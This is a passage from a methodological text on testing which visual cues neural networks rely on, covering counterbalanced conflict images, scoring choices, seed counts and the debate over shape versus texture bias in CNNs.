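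Using other class pairs is a stronger check because it changes the cues themselves. Shah and colleagues' result also held for the digits 1 and 4, but a 1 usually has less ink than a 4, so brightness was still a possible cue. The digits 4 and 9 would be a better choice because they use similar amounts of ink.

Results are more convincing if they hold across several families of images. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* found strong reliance on predictive textures in simple shapes, handwritten digits and photographs. But if the texture is the more repetitive cue in all of these families, repetition could still explain the result.

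### A counterbalanced design

Counterbalancing means giving each cue every advantage equally often. Suppose each image contains a coloured disc and a green shape on a black background. The disc is pure red or pure blue, and the shape is a triangle or a square. Every object uses a single colour channel at full strength, so objects of equal area also have equal total pixel values. (A white shape would use all three channels and have three times the total.)

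The experimenter varies which object is larger, which is on the left and which colour goes with which shape. This gives $2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8$ training sets:

| Set | Larger object | Object on the left | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disc | disc | red, triangle | blue, square |
| 2 | disc | disc | red, square | blue, triangle |
| 3 | disc | shape | red, triangle | blue, square |
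| 4 | disc | shape | red, square | blue, triangle |
| 5 | shape | disc | red, triangle | blue, square |
| 6 | shape | disc | red, square | blue, triangle |
| 7 | shape | shape | red, triangle | blue, square |
| 8 | shape | shape | red, square | blue, triangle |

The conflict images for set 1 are the training images for set 2, and vice versa, so an odd-looking combination affects both sides of the comparison. With ten seeds per set, the experiment needs 80 networks. The experimenter records the share of conflict images that each network classifies by colour.

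Suppose that this share averages 95% in the four sets with the larger disc and 25% in the four with the larger shape. An experimenter who ran only the first four sets would report a very strong preference for colour. The average over all eight is 60%, so most of that apparent preference came from size. Averaging the log-odds instead gives about 72%, because log-odds give more weight to differences near 100%. Both averages show a preference for colour, but its strength depends on the scale, so the experimenter should also report the results for each set.

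The triangle and the square can't be alike in everything but shape. If both cover 1,600 pixels, the square is 40 pixels wide, while a triangle as tall as it is wide is about 57 pixels wide. If both are 40 pixels wide, the triangle covers only 800 pixels. The experimenter could vary the size of both shapes from image to image, so that neither width nor area reliably identifies the shape. Each additional factor with two settings doubles the number of training sets, so ten factors would require 1,024.

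### Can matching remove the difference under study?

One objection to matching is that some of these differences are part of what makes colour and shape different cues. If an experimenter makes the colour cue as hard to extract as shape, the network may stop preferring colour because the cue no longer behaves like ordinary colour. Hermann and colleagues take a related view, since their definition of availability deliberately includes signal strength and the number of copies.

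The choice of what to match can also determine the answer. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) degraded one cue at a time in photographs and found that networks lost more accuracy when shape was degraded than when texture was. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, objected that the two kinds of degradation might not do equal damage. They measured damage as

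$$1 - \frac{J_{\text{degraded}}}{J_{\text{clean}}},$$

where $J$ is the spread between categories divided by the spread within them, calculated from hand-designed image features. At equal damage, blurring the texture cost all five convolutional networks more accuracy than warping the shape did, which reverses the earlier conclusion.

Matching may not be the only reason for the reversal. Jiang and colleagues warped the images, whereas the earlier method shuffled patches of them. Even before matching, blur did more harm than warping in four of the five networks in their example. They also matched the distortions by the damage done to hand-designed features, which may differ from the damage to the information a network uses. They acknowledge that their conclusion depends on the distortions and features chosen.

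An experimenter who wants to predict which cue a network will adopt from a given set of images should leave the natural differences between the cues in place. Finding out why the network adopts that cue requires equalising the suspected causes one at a time. If a preference for colour disappears once both cues are equally fast to learn, that is evidence that learning speed, or something tied to it, produced the preference, although the network would still rely on colour in the original images.

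## Choosing test images and scores

Even with well-matched cues, an experimenter has to choose images to test the network and scores to summarise its answers. Different choices can lead to opposite conclusions about the same network.

Suppose cues A and B each take the value +1 or −1, written $a$ and $b$. After perfectly confounded training, a network computes the score

$$s = 2a + b$$

and answers with the sign of $s$. In training $a$ and $b$ always equal the label, so the score is always 3 or −3 and the answer is always right. The network uses both cues, but A counts twice as much as B.

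### Why a matched validation set reveals nothing

A validation set that keeps the confound contains only images in which $a = b$. Networks that compute $2a$, $2b$ or $2a + b$ all get 100% on it, however many images it contains.

Models with similar scores on matched data can behave very differently on other data. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They varied only the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the examples. On new examples like those in the training set, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On pairs of sentences with the same words but different meanings, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for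 Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports the same kind of sensitivity to the random seed in image, medical and language systems.

Correlations between a cue and the network's answers don't help either, because on diagonal images every cue correlates perfectly with the answers. Correlations can mislead even when the confounding is only partial. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on synthetic images in which one feature had a correlation of −0.8 with the label, then audited it on images in which that correlation was positive. An audit based on correlations between features and outputs got the direction of the feature's effect right in only 18% of 60 cases, while a method that used the model's internal gradients got it right in 92%. The researchers determined the right direction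 by changing the feature and measuring the effect.

### Every conflict image is unfamiliar

After perfectly confounded training, every conflict image lies outside the training distribution, so the network has to extrapolate.

Hooker and Mentch (2019) argue in *Please Stop Permuting Features* that this makes randomised tests misleading. In their example, a model uses both sex and pregnancy, so shuffling pregnancy status among the records would test it on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. In a simulation with ten features, they gave two features a correlation of 0.9 and the same true weight as three others. Shuffling made the correlated pair look more important than those three in random forests (averages of many decision trees) and small neural networks, but linear models kept the correct ranking.

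The objection is weaker here. Hooker and Mentch wanted to recover a known function, and extrapolation distorted their estimate. After diagonal training, a blue triangle has no correct label, and the experimenter wants to learn how the network extrapolates. The result describes how the network treats new combinations, but doesn't establish how much each cue contributed on the training images.

One way to avoid extrapolation is to shuffle A only among examples with similar values of B. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) warns that this can greatly underestimate the importance of highly correlated features. When A and B are perfectly confounded, all images with the same value of B also have the same value of A, so the shuffle changes nothing and both cues appear to have no importance.

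### Three tests of the same network

Conflict images, in which the two cues indicate different classes, show which cue determines the network's answer. The example network gives a score of 1 when $a = +1$ and $b = -1$, and a score of −1 in the reverse case. Its answer always matches A, so an experimenter who only counted answers would conclude that it ignores B.

Randomising B, as Shah and colleagues did with blocks of coordinates, shows how much the network's performance depends on B while A still gives the right label. When B has two equally common values, half of the randomised images are diagonal images and half are conflict images. The example network gets 100% on both halves.

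Single-cue images show whether the network can classify by one cue when the other gives no information. If A is absent, $a = 0$ and the score is $b$, so the network follows B perfectly, although it never did so on conflict images.

The table compares this network with one that uses only A. Ranking is the chance that a random image labelled +1 scores higher than a random image labelled −1, counting ties as half.

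| Test | Measure | Network computing $2a$ | Network computing $2a + b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| conflict images | share of answers that follow A | 100% | 100% |
| B randomised, label from A | accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| B randomised, label from A | ranking | 100% | 100% |
| B randomised, label from A | average size of score | stays at 2 | falls from 3 to 2 |
| A randomised, label from B | accuracy | 50% | 50% |
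| A randomised, label from B | ranking | 50% | 75% |
| A absent, label from B | accuracy | 50% | 100% |

Accuracy reveals the network's use of B only when A is absent. Ranking reveals it when the experimenter randomises A, but not B. With A randomised, images labelled +1 score 3 or −1 and images labelled −1 score 1 or −3, so three of the four possible pairs are in the right order. The AUC that Shah and colleagues use would be about 0.83 instead of 0.50. The size of the scores reveals the use of B even when accuracy and ranking are perfect.

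The experimenter should record the raw scores as well as the probabilities. If the scores are log-odds, scores of 3 and 1 correspond to probabilities of 95% and 73%. Multiplying both weights by ten raises the scores to 30 and 10 and both probabilities to above 99.99%, although B still has half the weight of A.

### What scores on complete images leave open

A fall in the size of the scores need not mean that the network treats B as evidence for a label. Because $a^2 = 1$ whenever A is present,

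$$2a + b = a(2 + ab).$$

The right-hand side describes a network that bases its answer on A and is more confident when the cues agree. It might behave this way because unfamiliar combinations lower its confidence. The two descriptions give identical scores on every image that contains both cues at full strength, but when A is absent, the first gives $b$ and the second gives 0.

Single-cue images can also mislead if used alone. A network could compute $2a$ whenever A is present and use $b$ only when A is missing. It would follow B perfectly on single-cue images that show B, but B would have no effect on any complete image. The experimenter therefore needs both single-cue and complete images.

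Weakening A instead of removing it can reveal the use of B from the network's answers alone. The example network switches to B once A's strength falls below half of B's. Hermann and colleagues used a grid of probes that has this advantage. Their reliance score is 1 for a network that uses only A. The example network scores 0.5 if both strengths vary evenly between −1 and +1, but it would score 1 on the four full-strength combinations alone.

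Results from *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* show the difference between conflict and single-cue images in practice. In its experiment with textures laid over photographs, the labels followed the object, which could be any of ten kinds:

| Texture during training | Conflict images: object answer | Conflict images: texture answer | Texture removed: object answer |
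|---|---|---|---|
| unrelated to the label | 56.9% | 4.9% | 65.9% |
| always predicts the label | 11.4% | 85.5% | 35.6% |
| always predicts the label, degraded images | 5.6% | 77.3% | 12.9% |

When trained on clean images with a perfectly predictive texture, the classifiers named the object in only 11.4% of conflict images, close to the 10% expected from guessing. They named it in 35.6% of images without the texture, so they had learned something about the objects. Classifiers trained on degraded images showed little sign of such learning, but they were tested on clean images, and that change may have lowered their scores.

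### Removing a cue and using new values

Removing a cue from a picture is harder than setting a number to zero. A grey triangle contains equal amounts of red, green and blue, so a network that uses only the red channel could treat grey as a weak red. In the texture experiment, the images meant to show texture alone still contained a blurred photograph at 10% strength, because the researchers had no outlines for cutting out the object.

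Images with neither cue are a useful control. If the network gives nearly all of them the same label, its outputs for single-cue images may partly reflect that default.

Another option is to give one cue a value that never appeared in training. If the training colours were red, blue and green, an orange triangle has a familiar shape but a new colour. A network that uses shape should label it a triangle. A network that uses only colour will probably choose the class with the most similar colour, which may be red. If the training triangles were red, that choice would make the network appear to use shape. The experimenter should therefore try several new colours with every shape and check whether the answers change with the colour or with the shape.

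Testing with new values of an irrelevant third cue, like those Hermann and Lampinen held out for validation, doesn't show which of two cues a network uses if those two remain confounded.

### Scoring floors

A score has meaning only in relation to what a network with a known rule would get. Recall that with two cues and $L$ values each, a pure-colour network scores $1/L$ on shape over all cells and 0 off the diagonal. With three values:

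| Network | Shape accuracy on the diagonal | Shape accuracy off the diagonal | Shape accuracy over all cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| pure shape | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| follows each cue in half of the conflicts | 100% | 50% | 66.7% |
| pure colour | 100% | 0% | 33.3% |
| random guessing | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

A pure-colour network and a guessing network have the same shape accuracy over all cells, so the experimenter should report diagonal and off-diagonal cells separately. If the network is perfect on the diagonal, its shape accuracy over all cells converts to the share $q$ of conflict images that it classifies by shape:

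$$q = \frac{L \times \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{shape}} - 1}{L - 1}.$$

A shape accuracy of 40% therefore means the network follows shape in 10% of conflicts if there are three values, and in 33% if there are ten.

The off-diagonal floor is zero only when there are two cues. With three cues that each take three values, 24 of the 27 cells are off the diagonal. Colour still agrees with shape in six of these, so a network that uses only colour scores 25% on shape across the 24 off-diagonal cells.

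Tests on agents also need a measured ceiling. Ramanauskas and Şimşek counted how often an agent reached each of two objects first, but an agent can step on one object by accident on its way to the other. When they tested an agent with a yellow line and an invisible object, it stepped on the invisible one about 20% of the time, so they treated a rate of 80% as a full preference. They also recorded how long each agent took, since a trained agent needed about four steps to reach a goal and a random one about 96. If a slow agent has a 50% choice rate, it may only be moving at random.

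### Answers that match no cue

With two possible labels, every answer to a conflict image matches one of the cues. With three or more, the network can also call a blue triangle a circle. These answers need their own column, because leaving them out can make a confused network look decisive. (The shape-bias ratio leaves them out.)

Some answers also match a cue by chance. In the texture experiment, classifiers trained with an unrelated texture got the object wrong in 43.1% of conflict images. If these mistakes were spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, 4.8% of all answers would match the texture. The actual figure was 4.9%, so there is no sign that the texture influenced these answers. Counting every wrong answer as a texture answer would have raised the figure to 43.1%.

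The test should also allow every label the network learned as an answer. Kim and colleagues describe a network that ranks "rabbit" first, "cat" second and "dog" third for an image whose two cues are a cat and a dog. If the test allows only "cat" and "dog", the answer becomes "cat", and the network appears to have recognised the cat even though it ranked "rabbit" higher.

### Conflicts among three cues

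With three cues, a single image can have each cue indicate a different class, like the small blue triangle that Scimeca and colleagues describe. The network's answer shows which cue is strongest for that image, but the network may not follow that cue when the other two both indicate another class.

Suppose the example network also has a cue C with a weight of 1.5, and each label's score is the sum of the weights of the cues that point to it. When the three cues point to different labels, the scores are 2 for A's label, 1.5 for C's and 1 for B's, so the network chooses A's label. If B and C point to the same label, that label scores 2.5 and the network chooses it instead. The answers in these two cases are enough to show that the network uses B, because C alone could not have beaten A.

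A three-way conflict needs at least three values per cue. The four-cue experiment on simple figures used three values, so at least two of the four cues pointed to the same label in every test image. Researchers running such an experiment should report the results for each pattern of agreement as well as the average over the grid.

### Why each seed matters

Suppose ten networks, trained on colours and shapes with three values each, average 66.7% on both colour and shape over all cells. Five of them could be pure-colour networks, with 100% on colour and 33.3% on shape, and the other five pure-shape networks. Or all ten could follow colour in half of the conflicts and shape in the other half. The averages are the same in both cases, even though individual networks mix the cues only in the second.

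The standard deviation would differ, but it is much less informative than a list of the ten scores. The median can also hide a split. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) reports median accuracies over five seeds for networks that judge whether two shapes are the same. In the two configurations that generalised best, one or two of the five seeds did much worse than the rest on all three tests with new kinds of image. These networks started from identical pretrained weights and differed only in the order of their training data.

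An average close to an extreme limits how much the individual networks can differ. In the card-sorting experiment, two of the architectures had an average colour accuracy close to 100% across ten networks. A single pure-shape network among the ten would have reduced that average to 93.3%.

One score per seed can still miss changes during training. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small language models on the ambiguous question-forming task, with 50 seeds per training set, and tested them every 2,000 steps on questions where the rules disagree. Accuracy on these questions settled at 0% or 100% in some runs and kept swinging in others, although accuracy on ordinary questions was stable in every run. The final score of an unstable run depends on when training stops, so Qin and colleagues also report the share of seeds that end above 95% or below 5%, which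 they treat as committed to one rule.

### How much ten seeds can establish

If none of ten networks chooses B, other seeds might still do so. Let $p$ be the true share of seeds that lead to B. The chance of seeing none in ten is $(1-p)^{10}$, and this falls to 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.26.$$

At 95% confidence, the true rate could therefore be as high as about 26%. The limit is 45% with five seeds, 9.5% with 30, and 3% with 100. An even split among ten seeds also leaves a wide 95% interval for the true rate, from about 19% to 81%.

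Some behaviours are much rarer than this. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, and only one of them strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. At that rate, ten seeds would have about a 2% chance of including such an agent, and about 1,500 seeds would be needed for a 95% chance.

Testing each network on more images does not solve this problem. A thousand conflict images are enough to estimate one network's rate to within about three percentage points, but they don't show how a network trained with another seed would behave. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) treats variation between seeds as a separate source of uncertainty. Its simulations show that including this variation raises the evidence needed to claim that one model is better than another.

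These limits apply only to the parts of training that the seed changes. If every network starts from the same pretrained weights, the result applies only to fine-tuning from those weights.

### A recommended procedure

1. Choose the test images, the scores, the number of seeds and the stopping rule before training. Never use conflict images to decide which version of a network to keep.
2. Test each network on new diagonal images. If it fails there, its answers to conflict images are hard to interpret.
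3. Test it on every off-diagonal cell, with equal numbers of images per cell and all the labels available. Count the answers that match each cue and those that match none, and report each cell as well as the total.
4. Record the raw scores. Randomise each cue in turn, keep the label given by the other cue, and compare accuracy, ranking and the size of the scores.
5. Test each cue alone, in several strengths if possible, and include images with neither cue. Use more than one way of removing a cue, such as a neutral value and several values that never appeared in training.
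6. With three or more cues, separate the images in which all the cues disagree from those in which some of them agree.
7. Repeat the tests at several points late in training to see whether the preference is stable.
8. Use at least ten seeds, or about 60 to rule out a rate above 5% when no network chooses the other cue. Plot every seed as its own point, and give the confidence interval for the share of seeds that choose each cue.

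## The dispute over stylised shape-texture images

The best-known conflict images combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) used them in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* to compare people with convolutional neural networks (CNNs), and concluded that the networks rely mainly on texture and people mainly on shape. Later researchers scored many new networks on the same images. Several groups now argue that the images and the score can mislead, but they disagree about which cues the networks use.

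### Making the images

Geirhos and colleagues first tested networks on black silhouettes and line drawings made from photographs. These have little or no texture, and the networks recognised far fewer of them than people did. But the networks had trained only on photographs, so they might have failed because the images looked unfamiliar. The researchers therefore used style transfer to make conflict images that still resembled photographs.

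Style transfer relies on the activations of a trained network. Let $F_{ip}$ be the activation of channel $i$ at position $p$ in one of its layers. A program adjusts the pixels of a new image until its activations resemble those of a photographed object and its Gram matrix

$$G_{ij} = \sum_p F_{ip}F_{jp}$$

resembles that of a texture photograph. The Gram matrix records which channels respond together, but the sum over positions discards where they respond. The program matches it over the whole picture, so the texture spreads into the background.

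The source images were 160 objects on white backgrounds, ten in each of 16 categories, and 48 textures, three per category. All four networks in the study classified every source image correctly. The animal textures were patches of skin or fur. For manufactured objects, the "texture" was often a photograph of many of the objects side by side, such as a group of bottles. The researchers made five images for each of the $16 \times 16$ pairings of shape and texture categories, 1,280 in total. The two categories matched in 80 of these, so 1,200 were conflict images.

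### What people and networks answered

Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second and then clicked on one of 16 icons. Their instructions did not mention shape or texture. The researchers scored people and networks by the shape-bias ratio, the share of shape answers among all answers that matched either the shape or the texture. People scored 95.9%, AlexNet 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%.

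The ratio excludes answers that match neither cue. With 16 possible answers, a network that guessed at random would match each cue in 6.25% of the images and have a ratio of 50%. A ratio near 50% could therefore come from equal use of both cues or from recognising nothing. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that many of the images seemed hard for both people and networks.

Geirhos and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet in which each photograph had the style of a randomly chosen painting. Texture no longer predicted the label, and the network's shape-bias ratio rose to 81%. They concluded that the preference for texture came from the training images rather than the architecture.

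Elephants in ImageNet photographs usually have both an elephant's shape and an elephant's skin. But unlike with a diagonal training set, nobody knows how strongly the two cues are correlated across ImageNet, or how well each one predicts the label. A network might rely on texture because it is easier to extract or because it is more reliable. Local detail is quite predictive. A BagNet limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right label among its top five for 70.0% of ordinary photographs, compared with 92.9% for ResNet-50. When the two networks were trained and tested on stylised photographs, the figures were 10.0% and 79.0%. The shape-bias ratio of a network trained on photographs therefore describes that network's behaviour, but is weak evidence of which cue it would use if shape and texture were equally predictive.

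### Suppressing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) make the opposing case in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They object that a forced choice between shape and texture leaves out colour. The test also measures which cue a network follows when the two conflict, which may differ from the cue it depends on in ordinary images.

They also object to the images. The texture applied to a stylised image brings colour and pieces of outline with it, and it covers the background as well as the object. Networks chose shape more often when Tartaglini and colleagues faded that background. Participants clicked on silhouette icons, which might have steered them towards shape when they were unsure.

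Burgert and colleagues instead degraded one cue at a time in 800 photographs from 16 categories and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt global shape, they cut each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, which were about 75 pixels wide. A 6 by 6 grid, with pieces about 37 pixels wide, also broke up local shape, meaning contours and object parts. A bilateral filter smoothed away texture while keeping strong edges, and converting the picture to grey removed colour. Twenty people did the same task, choosing from written category names. The table gives accuracy as a share of accuracy on the original photographs:

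| Suppressed cue | People | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| global shape | 97% | 83% | 94% | 96% |
| local shape | 76% | 28% | 62% | 76% |
| texture | 98% | 80% | 87% | 95% |
| colour | 100% | 92% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, and that better training can greatly reduce this reliance without changing the architecture. In a separate test on all 1,000 ImageNet categories, classification depended more on local shape than on texture for 88% of the categories. Networks trained on aerial and satellite pictures depended more on texture, and many of those trained on medical images depended more on colour.

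The comparison between cues is less reliable than the table suggests. Jiang and colleagues objected that the distortions might not damage shape and texture equally, and Burgert and colleagues' own measurements support this. Shuffling a 6 by 6 grid left about 18% of the shape information, while the bilateral filter left about 52% of the texture information. Shuffling may therefore have reduced accuracy more partly because it removed more information about its target cue.

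Shuffling also creates false edges where the pieces meet. Burgert and colleagues tested the effect of these edges by copying only them from a shuffled picture onto the intact one. With an 8 by 8 grid, the ResNet-50 with basic training scored 0.54 with the added edges and 0.07 with full shuffling. The false edges could therefore account for about half of the loss, although they also interrupt some real contours.

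Even with perfect distortions, suppression tests and conflict tests would measure different things. The earlier network that computes $2a + b$ from two cues still classifies correctly when the experimenter removes either cue, so suppression makes both look unimportant, although the network's output follows A whenever the cues conflict. Similarly, a network could follow texture in a stylised image and still recognise most smoothed photographs by their shape. A high score after texture suppression shows that the network can classify well without much of the texture, but not that it would ignore texture when texture and shape conflict.

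### Leakage and unrecognisable cues

Kim and colleagues examined whether stylised images contain usable shapes and textures. They compared which categories networks recognised in stylised images, silhouettes and line drawings. Recognition of the stylised shapes correlated with recognition of the line drawings but not the silhouettes, so the shape cue was mostly local edges rather than overall form. Recognition of the textures also correlated with the shape tests, which suggests that the texture cue contained some shape information. Some overlap is expected because a texture made of bottles contains the shapes of bottles.

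In some images one cue nearly disappears, as when an elephant's skin texture covers a keyboard's shape. When Kim and colleagues asked people to name both cues in the stylised images, participants named 78% of the shapes but only 42% of the textures.

The replacement set, REFINED-BIAS, has 6,000 images from 20 categories. Ten categories, such as hourglasses, have distinctive shapes, and the other ten, such as strawberries, have distinctive textures. The shape images are white outlines on black, and the texture images consist of rearranged patches from inside the object. The table compares the two sets. Fleiss' kappa measures how much people agree, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

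| Measure | Old shapes | Old textures | New shapes | New textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| people's accuracy | 78% | 42% | 99% | 87% |
| agreement between people (kappa) | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| CNNs' accuracy, all labels allowed | 4% | 21% | 46% | 63% |
| CNNs' accuracy, restricted labels | 20% | 30% | not given | not given |

The new images are clearly easier to recognise, but part of the improvement may come from an easier task. Each new image contains only one cue, whereas people had to find two in each stylised image.

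The last two rows show the effect of restricting the allowed answers. An ImageNet network has 1,000 labels, and the standard scoring considers only those that belong to the benchmark's categories. This greatly inflates how much the networks seem to recognise, but it has less effect on their apparent preference. Across the 14 CNNs that Kim and colleagues list individually, the restriction raises the average shape-bias ratio only from about 17% to 19%. (These figures fit poorly with the average accuracies in the table, which would imply ratios of 16% and 40%.)

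### A score for each cue

The shape-bias ratio also does not measure how well a network recognises shapes or textures overall, and better pictures would not solve this problem. A network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has a ratio of 0.8, and so does a network that recognises 80% and 20%. The ratio can rise because a network has become worse at recognising textures, even if it has not improved on shapes.

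Kim and colleagues therefore score each cue separately. They rank all of a network's labels from most to least likely and calculate

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i},$$

where $N$ is the number of images and $r_i$ is the rank of the correct label for image $i$. An image contributes 1 if the correct label comes first, 1/2 if it comes second and 1/100 if it comes hundredth. Shape preference is shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities.

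Four networks with the same ResNet-50 architecture show how far this can depart from the old ratio:

| Training | Old shape-bias ratio | New shape sensitivity | New texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary photographs | 22% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| photographs and stylised photographs | 37% | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| mixed and partly masked photographs | 20% | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| strong adversarial training | 74% | 0.43 | 0.50 |

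The adversarially trained network is by far the most shape-biased of the four by the old ratio, yet it is the worst at recognising shapes in the new images. Training on mixed and masked photographs greatly improved shape recognition, but the old ratio fell slightly because the network also recognised textures well. The old ratio is therefore a poor measure of whether a training method has improved a network's use of shape.

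The adversarially trained network may still follow shape in most conflicts between shape and texture, and the new scores can't rule this out because the new images contain none. The ordinary ResNet-50's near-equal sensitivities show that it recognises these particular outlines and texture patches about equally well, but not which cue it would follow if an image contained both.

The choice of categories also affects the results. Kim and colleagues judged their benchmark partly by whether it measured an increase in shape preference after four kinds of training that they expected to cause one. All four increases were statistically significant with the distinctive categories they chose, but none was significant with less distinctive ones. They regard this as a reason to use distinctive categories, but it also means that the benchmark's results may not apply to ordinary objects.

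### Whole-object shape

Outlines and shuffled pieces do not directly test whether a network uses the arrangement of an object's parts. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tested this with pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces. For example, the pieces form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another.

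They made the pairs with a diffusion model, a program that turns random noise into a picture by removing a little noise at a time. At each step, the program estimates the noise to remove for the wolf arrangement, rearranges the pieces, and makes another estimate for the elephant. It then undoes the rearrangement in the second estimate and combines the two. The finished pieces can form either animal, so it's impossible to tell which one an image shows without knowing the pieces' positions.

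The Configural Shape Score is the share of 72 pairs in which a network names both pictures correctly. With nine categories, guessing scores about 1.2%. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 16.67%, and a supervised vision transformer scored 23.61%. SigLIP, a vision transformer trained to match images with captions, scored 77.78% with nearly the same ImageNet accuracy as the supervised one. BagNets scored between 1.4% and 5.5%, which suggests that small details at the joins between pieces are not enough to solve the task.

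The score is strict because both pictures in a pair must be answered correctly. If ResNet-50 were equally accurate on both pictures and its errors were independent, a score of 16.67% would correspond to about 41% accuracy on single pictures. Some failures could also come from pictures it would not recognise in any arrangement, since the animals look like paintings in black on a grey background.

Doshi and colleagues provide some direct evidence that high scores depend on each patch using information from distant parts of the image. They tested DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. When they limited each patch in a middle layer to information from patches at most two steps away, the score dropped sharply. Limiting each patch to more distant patches instead made little difference.

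Training on stylised images, adversarial training and keeping only a network's strongest activations all raised the shape-bias ratio considerably, but had little or no effect on the Configural Shape Score. Across 86 networks, the correlation between the two measures was 0.64. So a network can have a high shape-bias ratio because it relies less on texture, without being any more sensitive to the shape of the whole object. *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?* (2023) had already questioned whether a high ratio shows that a network uses global shape.

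### What survives of the original claim

Later researchers reproduced the basic observation, obtaining ratios of about 20% for ResNet-50 on the original images, so the dispute is about how to interpret it. The gap between people and older CNNs also appears with a different method. When Burgert and colleagues broke up local shape, people kept 76% of their accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 28%.

Control experiments by Geirhos and colleagues also address some of the objections. They cut texture photographs into the outlines of other objects and left the background white. People still mostly chose shape and the networks still leaned towards texture, though less strongly than before. This suggests that style transfer and textured backgrounds caused only part of the effect.

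In another control, the researchers told people to ignore shape and click on the texture. People still often chose the shape. This doesn't fully answer the objection to the silhouette icons, because they were present in that experiment too, and some participants may have failed to recognise the textures. But recognition alone is unlikely to explain the human result. Kim and colleagues found that people could name 78% of the shapes and 42% of the textures. If people's answers were proportional to those rates, their shape-bias ratio would be 65%, far below 95.9%.

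The evidence contradicts the claim that CNNs are inherently biased towards texture, but Geirhos and colleagues did not make that claim. They wrote that the bias was "not by design but induced by ImageNet training data". Burgert and colleagues likewise found large differences between two ResNet-50s with different training, and the same kind of network learned large Navon letters at least as accurately as small ones. The critics have instead undermined the use of the shape-bias ratio to measure how well a network uses shape.

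### Where the critics disagree

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs depend mostly on local shape, while Doshi and colleagues write that vision models "primarily harvest local texture cues". Part of this disagreement is about what the words mean. Burgert and colleagues count an ear or a section of outline as local shape. Doshi and colleagues call everything inside a piece local texture, and contrast it with the arrangement of the parts. Geirhos and colleagues define texture as a region whose statistics are the same throughout, which can contain small repeated shapes.

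Whatever this behaviour is called, both sets of results indicate that an ordinary ResNet-50 relies heavily on details smaller than the object and makes limited use of their arrangement. It kept 83% of its accuracy when images were cut into a 3 by 3 grid and the pieces rearranged, and it solved few of the anagrams. Both studies also found that models trained with captions were among the closest to people.

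The studies disagree more substantially about surface detail. Burgert and colleagues found that smoothing it away reduced the ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy by only a fifth. Kim and colleagues found that the same architecture recognised texture patches about as well as outlines, and Jiang and colleagues found a greater dependence on texture when the cues were equally damaged. The first two results are compatible, because a network may be able to use texture without needing it. The suppression results of Burgert and Jiang still conflict, and settling the disagreement would require testing several distortions of each cue at matched strengths.

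The critics also disagree about how to judge a benchmark. Kim and colleagues reject suppression as a measure of preference partly because it did not show the expected increase after training meant to promote shape. Burgert and colleagues could reply that this expectation may be wrong. The anagram results support this somewhat, since training on stylised images barely improved recognition of whole objects.

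### Which faults synthetic images avoid

Fully synthetic stimuli avoid several of these problems. An experimenter who picks a shape and a colour from two lists knows both cues exactly, and the colour itself contains no information about shape. The experimenter also sets how well each cue predicts the label in training, which nobody can do for a network already trained on ImageNet. The network is trained on the experiment's own labels, so the experimenter doesn't have to select 16 categories from 1,000. Training a separate network on each cue alone shows whether both cues are recognisable. To suppress a cue, the experimenter can resample its value instead of blurring or shuffling a photograph.

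Texture is a partial exception, because it can disrupt a colour that it covers, and because a pattern of small shapes, like a photograph of bottles, may count as either texture or shape depending on the definition.

Other faults also occur with synthetic images. The cues can differ in area, and the shape-bias ratio discards answers that match neither cue. Conflict images are also unfamiliar to the network after diagonal training, a problem that style transfer was meant to reduce.

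The choice of examples is also a problem for synthetic sets, because a network's preference could change with the shapes and textures used, as Kim and colleagues' results changed with the categories.

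## What a network stores and what it uses

A network that sorts blue triangles by colour may still detect their shape. Conflict images can show that shape did not decide the network's answer, but not whether its internal activations encode shape. Papers on shortcuts sometimes conflate these two claims.

Suppose the last layer before the output holds two numbers, $h = (a, b)$, where $a$ is the colour and $b$ is the shape, each +1 or −1. If the output weights are $(1, 0)$, the network's score is $a$, so its answers don't depend on shape, even though you can still read the shape from $b$. Another network with the same output weights might hold $(a, a)$. It would give the same answer as the first network on every image, but its last layer wouldn't store the shape.

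### How a decoder works

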